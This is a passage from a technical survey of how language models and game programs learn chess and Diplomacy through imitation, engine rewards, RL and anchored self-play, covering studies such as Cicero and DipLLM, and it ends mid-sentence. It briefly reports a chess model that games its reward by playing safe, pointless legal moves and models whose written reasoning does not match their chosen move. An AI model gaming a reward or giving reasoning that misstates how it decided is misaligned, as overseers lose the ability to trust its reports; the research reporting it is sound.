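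The scale of an engine reward also matters. Losing 100 centipawns is serious in an even position but hardly matters to a player who is a queen ahead. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three alternatives to centipawns: the probability of winning, the expected score (the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw), and the move's rank among the legal moves. Expected score gave the best results on puzzles. A plausible reason is that the probability of winning gives no credit for saving a lost game with a draw, while rank gives the second-best move nearly the full reward even if it loses the queen.

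Every grade also passes on some of the engine's knowledge, so a model that improves with an engine reward is learning from a stronger player as well as from its own experience.

### Too little chess to start from

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 puzzle positions. The dense reward was the probability of winning, as estimated by a separate chess network. With the puzzle reward, two of the three models failed completely. The dense reward generally worked better, but no model solved more than about 25–30% of the test puzzles. Chess models rated 1800 Elo solve about two-thirds of them.

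Hwang and colleagues then tried imitation before RL, fine-tuning two of the models on about 1,000 chess analyses by OpenAI's o3. Afterwards the models wrote fuller reasoning, but neither solved more puzzles, and one got worse.

The underlying problem seems to have been a lack of basic chess knowledge. Given a position and one to five moves, none of the original models ever wrote the resulting position correctly. The instruction-tuned versions picked the better of two moves 52–54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Hwang and colleagues concluded that RL alone cannot make up for chess knowledge missing from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

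Even the 25–30% may overstate what the models understood. The prompt listed the legal moves in standard notation, which marks a check with "+" and checkmate with "#". In one published answer, the model wrote that the black king was in the centre of the board, though it was in the corner, and still chose the correct move, Qg7#. The models did much worse with a notation that lacks these marks. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less of that notation in pretraining, but the loss of the hints could also explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues avoided standard notation because it gives these hints.

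A thousand analyses is also a small amount of data for imitation. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used about 40,000. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each puzzle with Stockfish's solution and asked it to write the reasoning as if finding the solution for the first time. Their model, Qwen3-4B, solved almost no puzzles before training, 40.9% after fine-tuning on these explanations, and 48.1% after RL on about 40,000 more puzzles. The RL stage used the same simple puzzle reward that had failed for two of Hwang and colleagues' models.

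The two studies' scores are not comparable, because Tang and colleagues counted only the first move of each solution while Hwang and colleagues required the whole solution. But Tang and colleagues' result shows that a puzzle reward can work if the model already solves a fair share of the puzzles. Their trained model also outscored Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8% without help. That lead is less surprising given that the solutions in the training data came from Stockfish.

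### Moves, lines and explanations

Dionisopoulos and colleagues tested which kind of data works best. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different datasets and then applied the same RL to each version. The main datasets were:

- Best Move: a position and the engine's best move, with no reasoning;
- Best Line: the best play for both sides over 4 to 6 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), followed by the change in centipawns, as in `e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4 [Δ-21]`;
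- factual questions, such as whether a king is in check or how many legal moves a queen has;
- verbalised search, in which a program turned a Stockfish search into sentences;
- guided explanations, in which another language model explained a line that the engine had supplied;
- selected answers, which were the better attempts of Llama 4 Maverick, a larger language model, at the test tasks.

The RL stage trained the model on four tasks: playing a good move without seeing a list of legal ones, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a given piece's legal moves. For the first task, the engine ranked all the legal moves from 1 (best) to 0 (worst). The RL method was a variant of GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

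In the first round, each version was fine-tuned on 15 million tokens and then trained with RL on about 8,000 prompts. After RL, the Best Move version played a legal move 93% of the time, and its legal moves had an average rank of 0.71, where random legal moves would average 0.5. Best Line played a legal move 85% of the time, with an average rank of 0.63, and selected answers did so 73% of the time, with an average rank of 0.60. Verbalised search played a legal move 67% of the time, and its average rank of 0.53 was hardly better than random.

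Some versions learned to play safe moves instead of good ones. One that trained only on the first task went from 34% to 82% legal moves, but their average rank fell from 0.63 to 0.52. More than half of its moves pushed an edge pawn or shuffled a king or rook, which is often legal and seldom disastrous. Training on all four tasks produced better moves.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues then fine-tuned on 60 million tokens of Best Move or Best Line data, with a little of the other datasets mixed in, and doubled the number of RL prompts. They trained a third version on both kinds of data, one after the other. The table gives results before and after RL. The reasoning score is an average of three ratings by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model.

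| Main fine-tuning data | Legal moves | Average rank | Best of five | Reasoning score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Move | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 29% → 60% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Best Line | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 28% → 57% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Best Move, then Best Line | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 31% → 62% | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| None (gpt-oss-120b) | 94% | 0.66 | 57% | – |

The Best Move and Best Line versions were about equally strong overall, although Best Move did better at choosing its own moves. Before RL, all three versions scored about the same on these measures, so the benefit of 60 million tokens of good data largely appeared only after RL. Best Line had the steadier RL run, which Dionisopoulos and colleagues attribute to the model learning how positions develop as well as which move to play. With only one large run of each kind, some of that difference could be chance. The final version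 was still not good at playing whole games and did poorly against o3, perhaps because its training positions came mostly from the middle and end of games.

### Why written-out search taught so little

Most of the tokens in the verbalised search data had little to do with chess, which is a problem because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token. The data otherwise seems well suited to training, since it contains candidate moves, the opponent's replies, evaluations and a correct conclusion, with no factual errors.

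Dionisopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on each dataset and measured the share of tokens in unseen examples that it could then predict with more than 99.5% confidence. The share was 71% for verbalised search, 29% for Best Move and 24% for Best Line. The program that generated the verbalised searches built its sentences from stock phrases, which the model soon memorised. A Best Move example has only about four tokens to learn, all of them part of the move, so the same number of tokens also covers many more positions.

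Predictability explains only part of the result. Only 10% of the tokens in the guided explanations were that easy to predict, yet that dataset worked no better than the selected answers. Ordinary prose is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to chess, and some of the explanations were wrong, including one that described a material imbalance that didn't exist.

### Reasoning that does not match the move

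The low reasoning score of the Best Move version after RL comes largely from unfaithful reasoning, in which the final move doesn't follow from what the model wrote. In one example, the model considered moving its king to f2, said something general about activating its rooks, and then answered b2b3, which it had never mentioned. RL made the reasoning less connected to the final move, but it also made the final moves much better and increased the share of moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal from 48% to 83%.

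The training helps explain this. Best Move data teaches a model to choose a move without writing anything first. The RL reward then depends only on the answer, so a model that can already choose a move without reasoning is not penalized for writing irrelevant reasoning first. Best Line data trains a model to write out consequences, which may make its written reasoning more useful for choosing a move.

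The type of data can't be all that matters, though, because the reasoning score of the pure Best Line version also fell in the smaller runs, from 4.2 to 2.4. The judge is also imperfect. Its faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with one human expert's and 0.43 with another's. Reading the reasoning can only show whether it is consistent with the move, so the model might still have chosen the move first and justified it afterwards.

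A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the move changes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a different set of chess models, before RL, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. While a model was writing out possible continuations, they replaced its guesses about the opponent's replies with the correct ones and let it continue. The model then solved more puzzles, so its answers depended on the written continuations.

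### How earlier training predicts the result of RL

Shen and colleagues built their models from scratch, which let them control how much chess each one had seen. The models have 5 million to 1 billion parameters and know no English. Their whole vocabulary is 81 tokens for describing chess moves. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using up to 52 billion tokens. This is behaviour cloning on a very large scale.
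2. It then learned from 33,000 puzzles to write several possible continuations before choosing one. Another chess model had proposed the continuations, and the training answer was the best of them.
3. Finally, it practised on 62,300 puzzles with GRPO and got a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was right.

Shen and colleagues ran the RL stage from 36 different starting points, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. The results roughly fit this formula:

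$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

$R$ is the share of fairly hard puzzles that the model solves on its first attempt, and $L$ is its loss in predicting human moves at the end of the first stage. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of tokens of human games, and $C$ the amount of compute used for RL. The reference amount $C_{\text{ref}}$ is $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

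The first term gives the score at the reference amount of RL and depends only on how well the model learned to predict human moves. The fitted curve is about $f(L) = 0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.85L}$. A model with a loss of 0.55 would solve 14% of the puzzles after that much RL, and one with a loss of 0.50 would solve 24%. The second term is how much the score rises for each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the number of human games the model has seen and, less strongly, with the model's size. A better-prepared model therefore starts RL at a higher level and improves faster.

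The typical error was about 2 percentage points when Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the others, and about 5 points when they predicted the largest models from the smaller ones. The formula assumes that scores keep rising steadily, so it stops working as a model nears its limit. They found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

The formula suggests that most of a fixed computing budget should go to the first stage. The best share for RL was about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Starting RL early from a weak model was a poor use of computing.

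In the second stage, fine-tuning on solutions alone gave better first attempts than fine-tuning on continuations followed by a solution. But the larger models trained to write continuations solved more puzzles at least once in sixteen attempts, so RL had more correct answers to reinforce. These continuations are a form of written-out search, like the data that worked so badly for Dionisopoulos and colleagues, but they contain only moves, without stock phrases.

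### Does RL only sharpen what imitation taught?

These results fit a common claim that RL makes language models more consistent at what they could already do but adds no new ability. Shen and colleagues summarise the dispute over this claim. Yue and colleagues argued for it in 2025 because base models, given enough attempts, solve at least as many problems as RL-trained ones. Yuan and colleagues argued that RL combines existing skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues found both outcomes on different problems. Hwang and colleagues took their models' low ceiling in chess as evidence that RL only amplifies existing abilities.

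The claim has three parts:

- RL can only reinforce moves that the model already plays.
- It mainly strengthens the moves that the model already prefers.
- After RL, the model therefore can't solve anything that it couldn't have solved before with more attempts.

Ordinary GRPO updates a model using moves it has sampled, so in the training positions it can reinforce only moves the model already plays. But what the model learns in one position can raise the probability of a move in a new position where it has never tried that move.

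Researchers can also make a model try moves that it would otherwise ignore. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the prompt lists the allowed moves, and the model answers eight times. If none of the answers is the engine's top move, the software deletes the moves already tried from the list and asks again, for up to four rounds. With the same number of rollouts, both the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models did better on puzzles when trained this way than with ordinary GRPO, and the smaller model trained this way beat the larger one trained with ordinary GRPO. The method also led to better moves in full games.

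So part of the ceiling in ordinary GRPO comes from too little exploration, not missing knowledge. However, the method relies on an engine to identify the best move and determine when to stop. Models trained on a fixed set of positions were better at puzzles, while those trained on positions from games against an engine were better at full games.

Shen and colleagues tested whether RL mainly strengthens moves the model already prefers. If RL did nothing but sharpen, the new policy would be the old one raised to a power:

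$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move gains probability, and the order of the moves never changes. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best fit after 750 RL updates was $\alpha = 1.35$, so RL sharpened the policy on average. But this sharpening accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two policies. Even with a separate $\alpha$ for each position, sharpening typically accounted for about half of the difference.

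The rest of the difference depended on how hard the puzzle was. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move the model already favoured. After learning from human games, the model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move in one hard puzzle. Fine-tuning on continuations spread the probability over many moves, though the correct one was still unlikely. RL then made the correct move the model's first choice. Sharpening alone could not have done this, because it never changes the order of the moves.

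The claim that RL doesn't let a model solve anything new has more support. For the larger models, RL raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt but barely changed the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. More training on human games was often a better way to raise the second figure. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern. RL raised their model's score on the easiest 100 puzzles from 51 to 65, while its score on the hardest 100 fell from 26 to 22, although a change of four puzzles could easily be chance.

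But sixteen attempts are too few to settle this. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a solution on each attempt, it will find it within sixteen attempts only 1.6% of the time, but within a thousand attempts 63% of the time. To refute the claim, researchers would need to find new puzzles that the model almost never solved before RL, even in many thousands of attempts, and usually solves afterwards. Puzzles with long solutions would be best, because they are much harder to solve by chance. With about 30 legal moves per position, random play finds a single correct move once in 30 attempts, but three in a row only once in 27,000.

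On the present evidence, RL in chess can turn an unlikely move into the model's first choice, so it does more than sharpen the model's existing preferences. But imitation strongly influences how well the model plays after RL and which puzzles it can solve within a few attempts.

### Adding chess knowledge from another network

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, addressed the lack of chess knowledge more directly. They connected a 3-billion-parameter language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. Extra layers let the language model use Leela's internal representation of the position. They first trained these layers on simple questions about the board, then on questions about positions up to eight moves ahead, which require the skill Hwang and colleagues' models lacked. They then fine-tuned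 the model on explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for up to 15,000 positions.

The model then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it named promising moves in a position and analysed what would happen after the best of them. It combined these analyses into a better explanation of the original position, then trained to write that explanation directly. This is still imitation, but each round's examples are better than the last because they include more lookahead. The model's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2730 for the median grandmaster in online blitz chess.

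Since Leela already played very well, much of this improvement may have come from learning to use and explain what Leela had computed. But a small language model can play at close to grandmaster level when it has a good source of chess knowledge, so the low scores of 2025 clearly did not reflect a general limit on language models in chess.

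## Seeking reward while staying close to human play

A chess move that Stockfish rates highly is good against almost anyone, but many orders in Diplomacy work only if another player cooperates. A program trained only to maximize reward can therefore become very good at working with copies of itself and still do badly with people.

### Why self-play can settle on the wrong conventions

In self-play, a program learns by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. In two-player zero-sum games, the right self-play methods converge to equilibrium play, which is safe against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee no longer holds when players can gain by cooperating, even with unlimited computing power. There may be many workable conventions, and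 people use only a few.

Suppose two allies must each attack either Munich or Burgundy. The attack succeeds only if they choose the same target, and success is worth 1 to each of them. Either shared choice is a Nash equilibrium, because neither ally can gain by switching alone. Two copies of a program trained by self-play will settle on one target. If human players usually choose the other, the program scores 1 with its copies and 0 with people. More self-play can't fix this, because the program already gets the full reward. Language is the extreme case, because self-play rewards any code the programs share, whether or not it resembles English.

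Even no-press Diplomacy has conventions, because players signal to each other through their orders. DORA, a program trained by self-play from random starting weights, was superhuman at a two-player version of the game. But in Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament, where each game had one program and six people, DORA averaged 13% of the score, slightly below the 14.3% that an equal split among seven players would give.

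Starting from imitation isn't enough to keep a policy close to human play. DNVI, a related program, started with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play, with nothing to keep its policy near that starting point. Its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on.

Imitation alone is too weak, though. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, a policy that copied human Diplomacy players averaged 8% of the score in a mixed pool of eight programs. A program that used the same kind of human-trained networks to search for better orders averaged 31%.

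### The piKL rule

The same paper introduced piKL, which searches for high-scoring orders but charges a cost for departing from human play. The cost is the KL penalty, here measured from an anchor policy $\tau$ that imitates people. Let $Q(a)$ be the average value of action $a$ against the other players' current policies, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. Each player in the calculation maximises

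$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help. That means the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ is the same constant $c$ for every action:

$$Q(a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda = c.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\log\tau(a) + Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

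So if one action is worth $\lambda$ more than another, its odds against the other are $e$, or about 2.7, times what they are under the anchor. In Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 means that an advantage of 10 percentage points has this effect.

Xu and colleagues, whose program DipLLM learns from piKL's results, write the rule without the division and call the penalty strength $\beta$:

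$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\{\beta\log\tau(a) + Q(a)\}.$$

The two versions agree only when $\beta = 1$. For example, suppose three moves have anchor probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 1, 2 and 3, so the move people are least likely to play has the highest value. At $\beta = 1$, the three terms are $0.6e = 1.63$, $0.3e^2 = 2.22$ and $0.1e^3 = 2.01$. Dividing each by their sum, 5.86, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

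| Penalty strength | $\exp\{\beta\log\tau + Q\}$ | Exact solution, $\tau\,e^{Q/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73, 0.25, 0.02 | 0.49, 0.35, 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.10, 0.26, 0.64 | third move above 0.999 |

Both versions favour the human move more as the penalty grows, but they differ at the extremes. With a very large penalty, the exact solution matches the anchor policy's mixture of moves, while the version without the division always plays the anchor's most likely move. At $\beta = 3$, that version already plays this move more often than people do. With a very small penalty, the exact solution always plays the best move, while the other version still plays the second-best about a quarter of the time in this example.

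In Diplomacy, $Q$ itself depends on what the other players do, and the rule changes their policies too. The search therefore has to repeat the calculation:

1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Each player picks one of its sets, using probabilities from the rule.
3. A value network estimates every player's final score from the position that would follow.
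4. The search updates the average value of each set of orders and returns to step 2.

After many rounds, the average of each player's policies is the result. (During the search, the rule divides by $\lambda$ plus a term that shrinks with each round, so it approaches the exact solution.)

With $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as that policy when playing against six copies of it. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders better. The small penalty probably raised the score by making the search's model of opponents more realistic, which helps only if the actual opponents play somewhat like people.

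### Expecting human play without copying it

A single $\lambda$ makes every player equally attached to the usual human moves. Bakhtin and colleagues' extension, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), draws a new $\lambda$ for each player in every round of the search. The higher a player's $\lambda$, the more that player sticks to the usual human moves instead of pursuing score.

This also lets the program play differently from how it predicts others will play. On most turns, the search drew $\lambda$ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for every player, but the program chose its own orders with 0.0001. At that setting, an advantage of a hundredth of a percentage point multiplies an action's odds by 2.7. The program therefore predicted roughly human play and came close to maximising its own score against that play.

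Bakhtin and colleagues then used DiL-piKL in self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. On each turn, the search computed a policy for every player. Training moved the policy network towards the search's policies and the value network towards the resulting scores. The human anchor stayed fixed throughout, so the penalty limited the total drift from it, and the value network learned what a position is worth when the players continue in a fairly human way.

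In the tournament, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the score over 50 games each, with standard errors of 4 points. Both scored well above DORA's 13%, but not clearly above the strongest regular human player, who averaged 25% over 13 games. BRBot, a program trained to play the best response to a pure imitation policy, averaged 23%. The gap between BRBot and Diplodocus in these games could be due to chance, but in a larger test among programs, BRBot scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28–29%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute BRBot's weaker results to its training opponent. They argue that an imitation policy makes blunders that people rarely make, so a program that trains against it learns to rely on them.

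### How Cicero combined planning with messages

Much the same team at Meta built Cicero for full-press Diplomacy, where players negotiate before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a planner, which learned from reward, with a dialogue model, which learned by imitation. The dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games. The planner gave it a plan to write about, so reward affected the content of its messages but never changed its weights.

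This division needs a way for the planner to control the messages. Cicero used "intents", sets of planned orders for the sender and recipient of a message. For example, if the intent has England supporting France's move from Belgium to Holland, the dialogue model might write that England will support the move.

To learn this, the model needed training messages labelled with intents, but the game records contained only messages and final orders. Final orders make poor labels because players lie and change their plans after later messages. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict orders from the conversation, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. To label a message, they cut the conversation off just after it and added lines in which both players said they had entered their orders. The model then predicted what the two players would do if they had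 just agreed. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the predictions included the orders discussed in the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

Diplomacy experts judged 93% of the finished model's unfiltered messages to be consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% without intents and 76% without either intents or a description of the board.

The planner also had to interpret other players' messages. Its anchor policy was an imitation model conditioned on the conversation, so false messages could easily mislead it. In one position, this model gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium instead, although England had agreed to nothing, and the model's probability for Belgium rose to 85%. In human games, people usually write such a message after a real agreement, so the model had learned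 to treat the thanks as evidence of one. piKL corrects this by also taking into account whether the orders would benefit the player expected to give them.

Cicero ran DiL-piKL separately with each of the other players, since the conversations were private. It then chose the orders that scored best against its predictions of their orders, with a small penalty ($\lambda = 0.003$) for orders that didn't fit what it had said. This made its messages largely honest when it sent them, because they described orders it planned to give. It recalculated the plan every time it sent or received a message.

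### Learning values without simulating conversations

The planner's value and policy networks were trained through anchored self-play. Simulating millions of conversations would have taken too much computation, so the self-play games had no messages. Instead, Bakhtin and colleagues used a single anchor policy for the orders of all seven players together. If France usually enters Burgundy on the turns when Germany supports the move, a joint policy can learn that the two orders tend to occur together without seeing the messages that arranged them.

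The resulting joint value network made the planner stronger against players who coordinate. Against six such programs, the planner scored 55% with the joint network and 47% with a value network trained with separate anchors. Against programs that acted independently, it scored 22% with the joint network and 26% with the separate one. A position's value depends on whether the other players can make deals, so the right values to learn depend on who will be playing.

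Training on reward also improved Cicero's planner more generally. Cicero's average score was 32.0% against six programs that imitated human orders and messages. When Bakhtin and colleagues replaced its value network with one trained only on human games, the score fell to 25.8%. Against six unmodified copies of Cicero, the weakened version scored 8.2%, well below an equal share of one-seventh.

### Filtering the messages

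Imitation left the dialogue model prone to contradicting itself and discussing impossible moves, so Cicero generated several candidate messages and filtered them. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, screened for nonsense and rejected 53% of the messages the model wrote in the games with people. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's own planned orders seem less likely.

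One filter used values learned from reward. It estimated how each candidate message would change the recipient's orders and how Cicero's planned orders would then score. If the scores for eight candidates differed enough, it dropped the lowest three. This could stop Cicero from telling a rival which province it was about to attack. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time, so the filter was useful but far from reliable.

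### Winning more by tactics than by cooperation

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the score and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%, but that figure is low partly because Cicero took so much of the score. An equal share, 14.3%, is a fairer comparison, and Cicero scored well above that too.

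This result doesn't show how much the messages helped. Bakhtin and colleagues' simulated games provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Against six imitation programs, Cicero's score fell to 13.7% when it sent no messages and rose to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many. But it scored slightly higher, 52.0%, when the extra messages were neither based on its plans nor filtered. The imitation programs had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so they responded to the number of messages rather than their content. Against six Ciceros, sending more messages made almost no difference.

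The orders from the human games are more informative. Cicero took part in an average of 2.6 successful cross-player supports per game. A cross-player support succeeds when one player's unit supports a move that another player actually makes. The orders Cicero would have given before any conversation included an average of 2.1, so talking helped it coordinate. Human players averaged 3.5.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly in 24 new games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them. That somewhat overstates its lead, because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong.

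To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned orders before negotiating. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient hadn't already planned the suggested order but then gave it. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's suggestions to each other. Cicero and the human players made suggestions at about the same rate per message.

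Part of the difference may be due to players trusting Cicero less from the start, rather than to what it wrote. They knew that some opponents were programs and became fairly good at identifying them. In the original league, people had not known that a particular game included a program.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which only three copies could send messages. The most effective kind of message, limited to content about game actions, added 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages from old games, and the true effect could easily be zero. Starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero therefore needed little good negotiation to play well against itself, though these games can't show how people respond to it. Together with the persuasion results, the games suggest that Cicero beat people mainly by choosing better orders.

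### DipLLM: copying the results of a search

In Cicero, the language model wrote messages and a smaller network proposed and evaluated orders with the help of search. Xu and colleagues' DipLLM uses a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to choose the orders directly. It plays no-press Diplomacy, so it sends no messages. Training worked as follows:

1. DipNet, an older network that imitates human players, played games to produce positions.
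2. A piKL search with DipNet as the anchor found good orders in those positions and estimated their values.
3. Software split each set of orders into one example per unit, because DipLLM chooses orders one at a time. Each prompt listed the candidate orders for that unit.
4. Fine-tuning taught the language model to choose the recorded order, giving more weight to orders with higher values.

In symbols, training maximises the average of

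$$e^{Q^d}\,\log\pi_\theta(a^d \mid s, a^{1:d-1}),$$

where $a^d$ is the order for unit $d$. Its value $Q^d$ has to allow for the orders that the remaining units might receive:

$$Q^d = \log\sum_{a^{d+1:D}}\exp\{Q(s,a^{1:D}) + \beta\log\tau(a^{1:D}\mid s)\}.$$

So $e^{Q^d}$ is the total weight of all complete sets of orders that begin in the chosen way. Suppose a player has two units, and the four possible sets have these weights: 6 for move and support, 1 for move and hold, 2 for hold and support, and 1 for hold and hold. The first unit should move with probability 7/10. If it does, the second should support with probability 6/7. The product is 6/10, which is that pair's share of the total weight. Xu and colleagues prove that this works for any number of units, so choosing one order at a time can in principle produce the same probabilities as choosing a complete set at once.

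Computing the sum would take too long, so they approximate it using only the recorded set of orders. Every order in a turn then gets the same weight, so a pointless order by one unit counts as much as the attack that made the turn successful. GRPO similarly gives every turn of a winning game the same advantage.

Llama scored much higher when it chose its orders one at a time. Against six copies of DipNet, the original Llama scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them one by one. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.8% and 29.4%.

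### How DipLLM compared with Cicero

Xu and colleagues' main comparison used a pool of trained programs that did not search during play. DipLLM averaged 23.0% of the score and Cicero 20.8%. This version of Cicero lacked the search and messaging that made the full system strong against people.

They also tested DipLLM without search against six copies of Cicero that did search. They report that DipLLM won more than 14.3% of its games, or one in seven, at every amount of search they tried for Cicero. But another table in the paper gives DipLLM a win rate of 13.1% against Cicero without search of its own and 15.6% with it. Some games end without a winner, so seven equal players would each win less than one game in seven, and the 13.1% doesn't necessarily mean that DipLLM was weaker. Scores are a better measure because they always add up to one, and DipLLM scored 16.7% in the games where its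 win rate was 13.1%. The evidence supports a small advantage over Cicero in no-press play, but DipLLM wasn't tested against people.

Xu and colleagues claim that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data. Cicero's developers had not published the number of self-play games, so Xu and colleagues estimated it from the number of GPUs used. DipLLM also relied on DipNet, which had learned from about 150,000 human games, and on the values from the search. The 1.5% figure is therefore a rough estimate of the new games DipLLM needed once those resources existed. The comparison with DipNet is more reliable. DipLLM overtook DipNet after both had trained on the same 100 games, and led by 6.7 percentage points after 500.

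Xu and colleagues also prove that their learning objective leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but only in two-player zero-sum games. Diplomacy has seven players, so they rely on earlier experiments to argue that the idea carries over. The proof also assumes that players apply the rule exactly over many rounds, whereas the language model is fine-tuned on a sample of the results.

Even with two players, the guarantee can be weak. It ensures only that neither player could gain more than $\beta\log(1/\tau_{\min})$ by switching strategy, where $\tau_{\min}$ is the anchor's probability for its least likely set of orders. The search uses $\beta = 0.1$, so if that probability is one in a thousand, the limit is 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. At one in a million, the limit is 1.38, which is more than a player could ever gain on that scale.

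### Is reward-weighted copying imitation or reinforcement learning?

DipLLM's training has features of both imitation and reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every recorded move equally, while DipLLM gives more weight to orders with higher expected scores. But the weights are always positive, so training makes even a bad order slightly more likely, whereas RL with a baseline would make it less likely. DipLLM also never learns from games it has played itself, so it can't find and correct its own mistakes.

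The weights may not matter much. The recorded orders already come from the search, so copying them without weights would also teach the model the search's policy. If the values are ordinary Diplomacy scores between 0 and 1, an order worth 0.3 counts only 1.2 times as much as an equally human-like order worth 0.1. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned baseline lacked value weights, but it also chose all its orders at once, so its poor results don't show what the weights contributed.

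DipLLM's training is imitation because it doesn't learn from its own play. It imitates the results of a search that used reward, so it can become stronger than DipNet, whose games supplied the positions. Diplodocus also trained its policy network on search results, but its training was RL because its own play produced each new set of positions and the next search used the improved networks.

Xu and colleagues trained DipLLM to copy a search, which worked better than the alternatives they tried. Against six DipNets, DipLLM scored 29.3%, compared with 23.4% for a version trained with PPO and 1.2% for one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected actions. The search gives a value for each turn's orders, which is much more informative than a result at the end of a long game. However, the search has to run before the language model can start learning. Xu and colleagues suggest having the model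 generate its own data through self-play instead.

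## Learning by self-play in two-player games

Researchers have trained language models by self-play in two-player games much simpler than Diplomacy, such as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Self-play needs no expert records or outside opponent. Several research groups also report that models trained on these games got better at mathematics, but that gain is much harder to establish than better play at the games themselves.

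### Choosing the opponent

The simplest training opponent is one that never changes, such as another language model. Progress is easy to measure because the win rate should rise. But the model can raise its win rate just by learning that opponent's weaknesses. If the opponent is far too strong, the model loses every game and there are no wins to reinforce.

In the simplest form of self-play, the model plays against a current copy of itself. Both sides remain evenly matched as the model improves, so it always has a mix of wins and losses to learn from. But the opponent changes with every update, so a strategy that was just winning may stop working.

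A pool of past opponents is a compromise. The training software saves copies of the model at intervals and draws one as the opponent for each game. In the version in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), it picks the latest copy with a set probability and otherwise picks evenly among the older ones. Even picking wastes many games on weak early copies, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. An alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play, makes the choice depend on how often the learner $A$ beats each past copy $B$:

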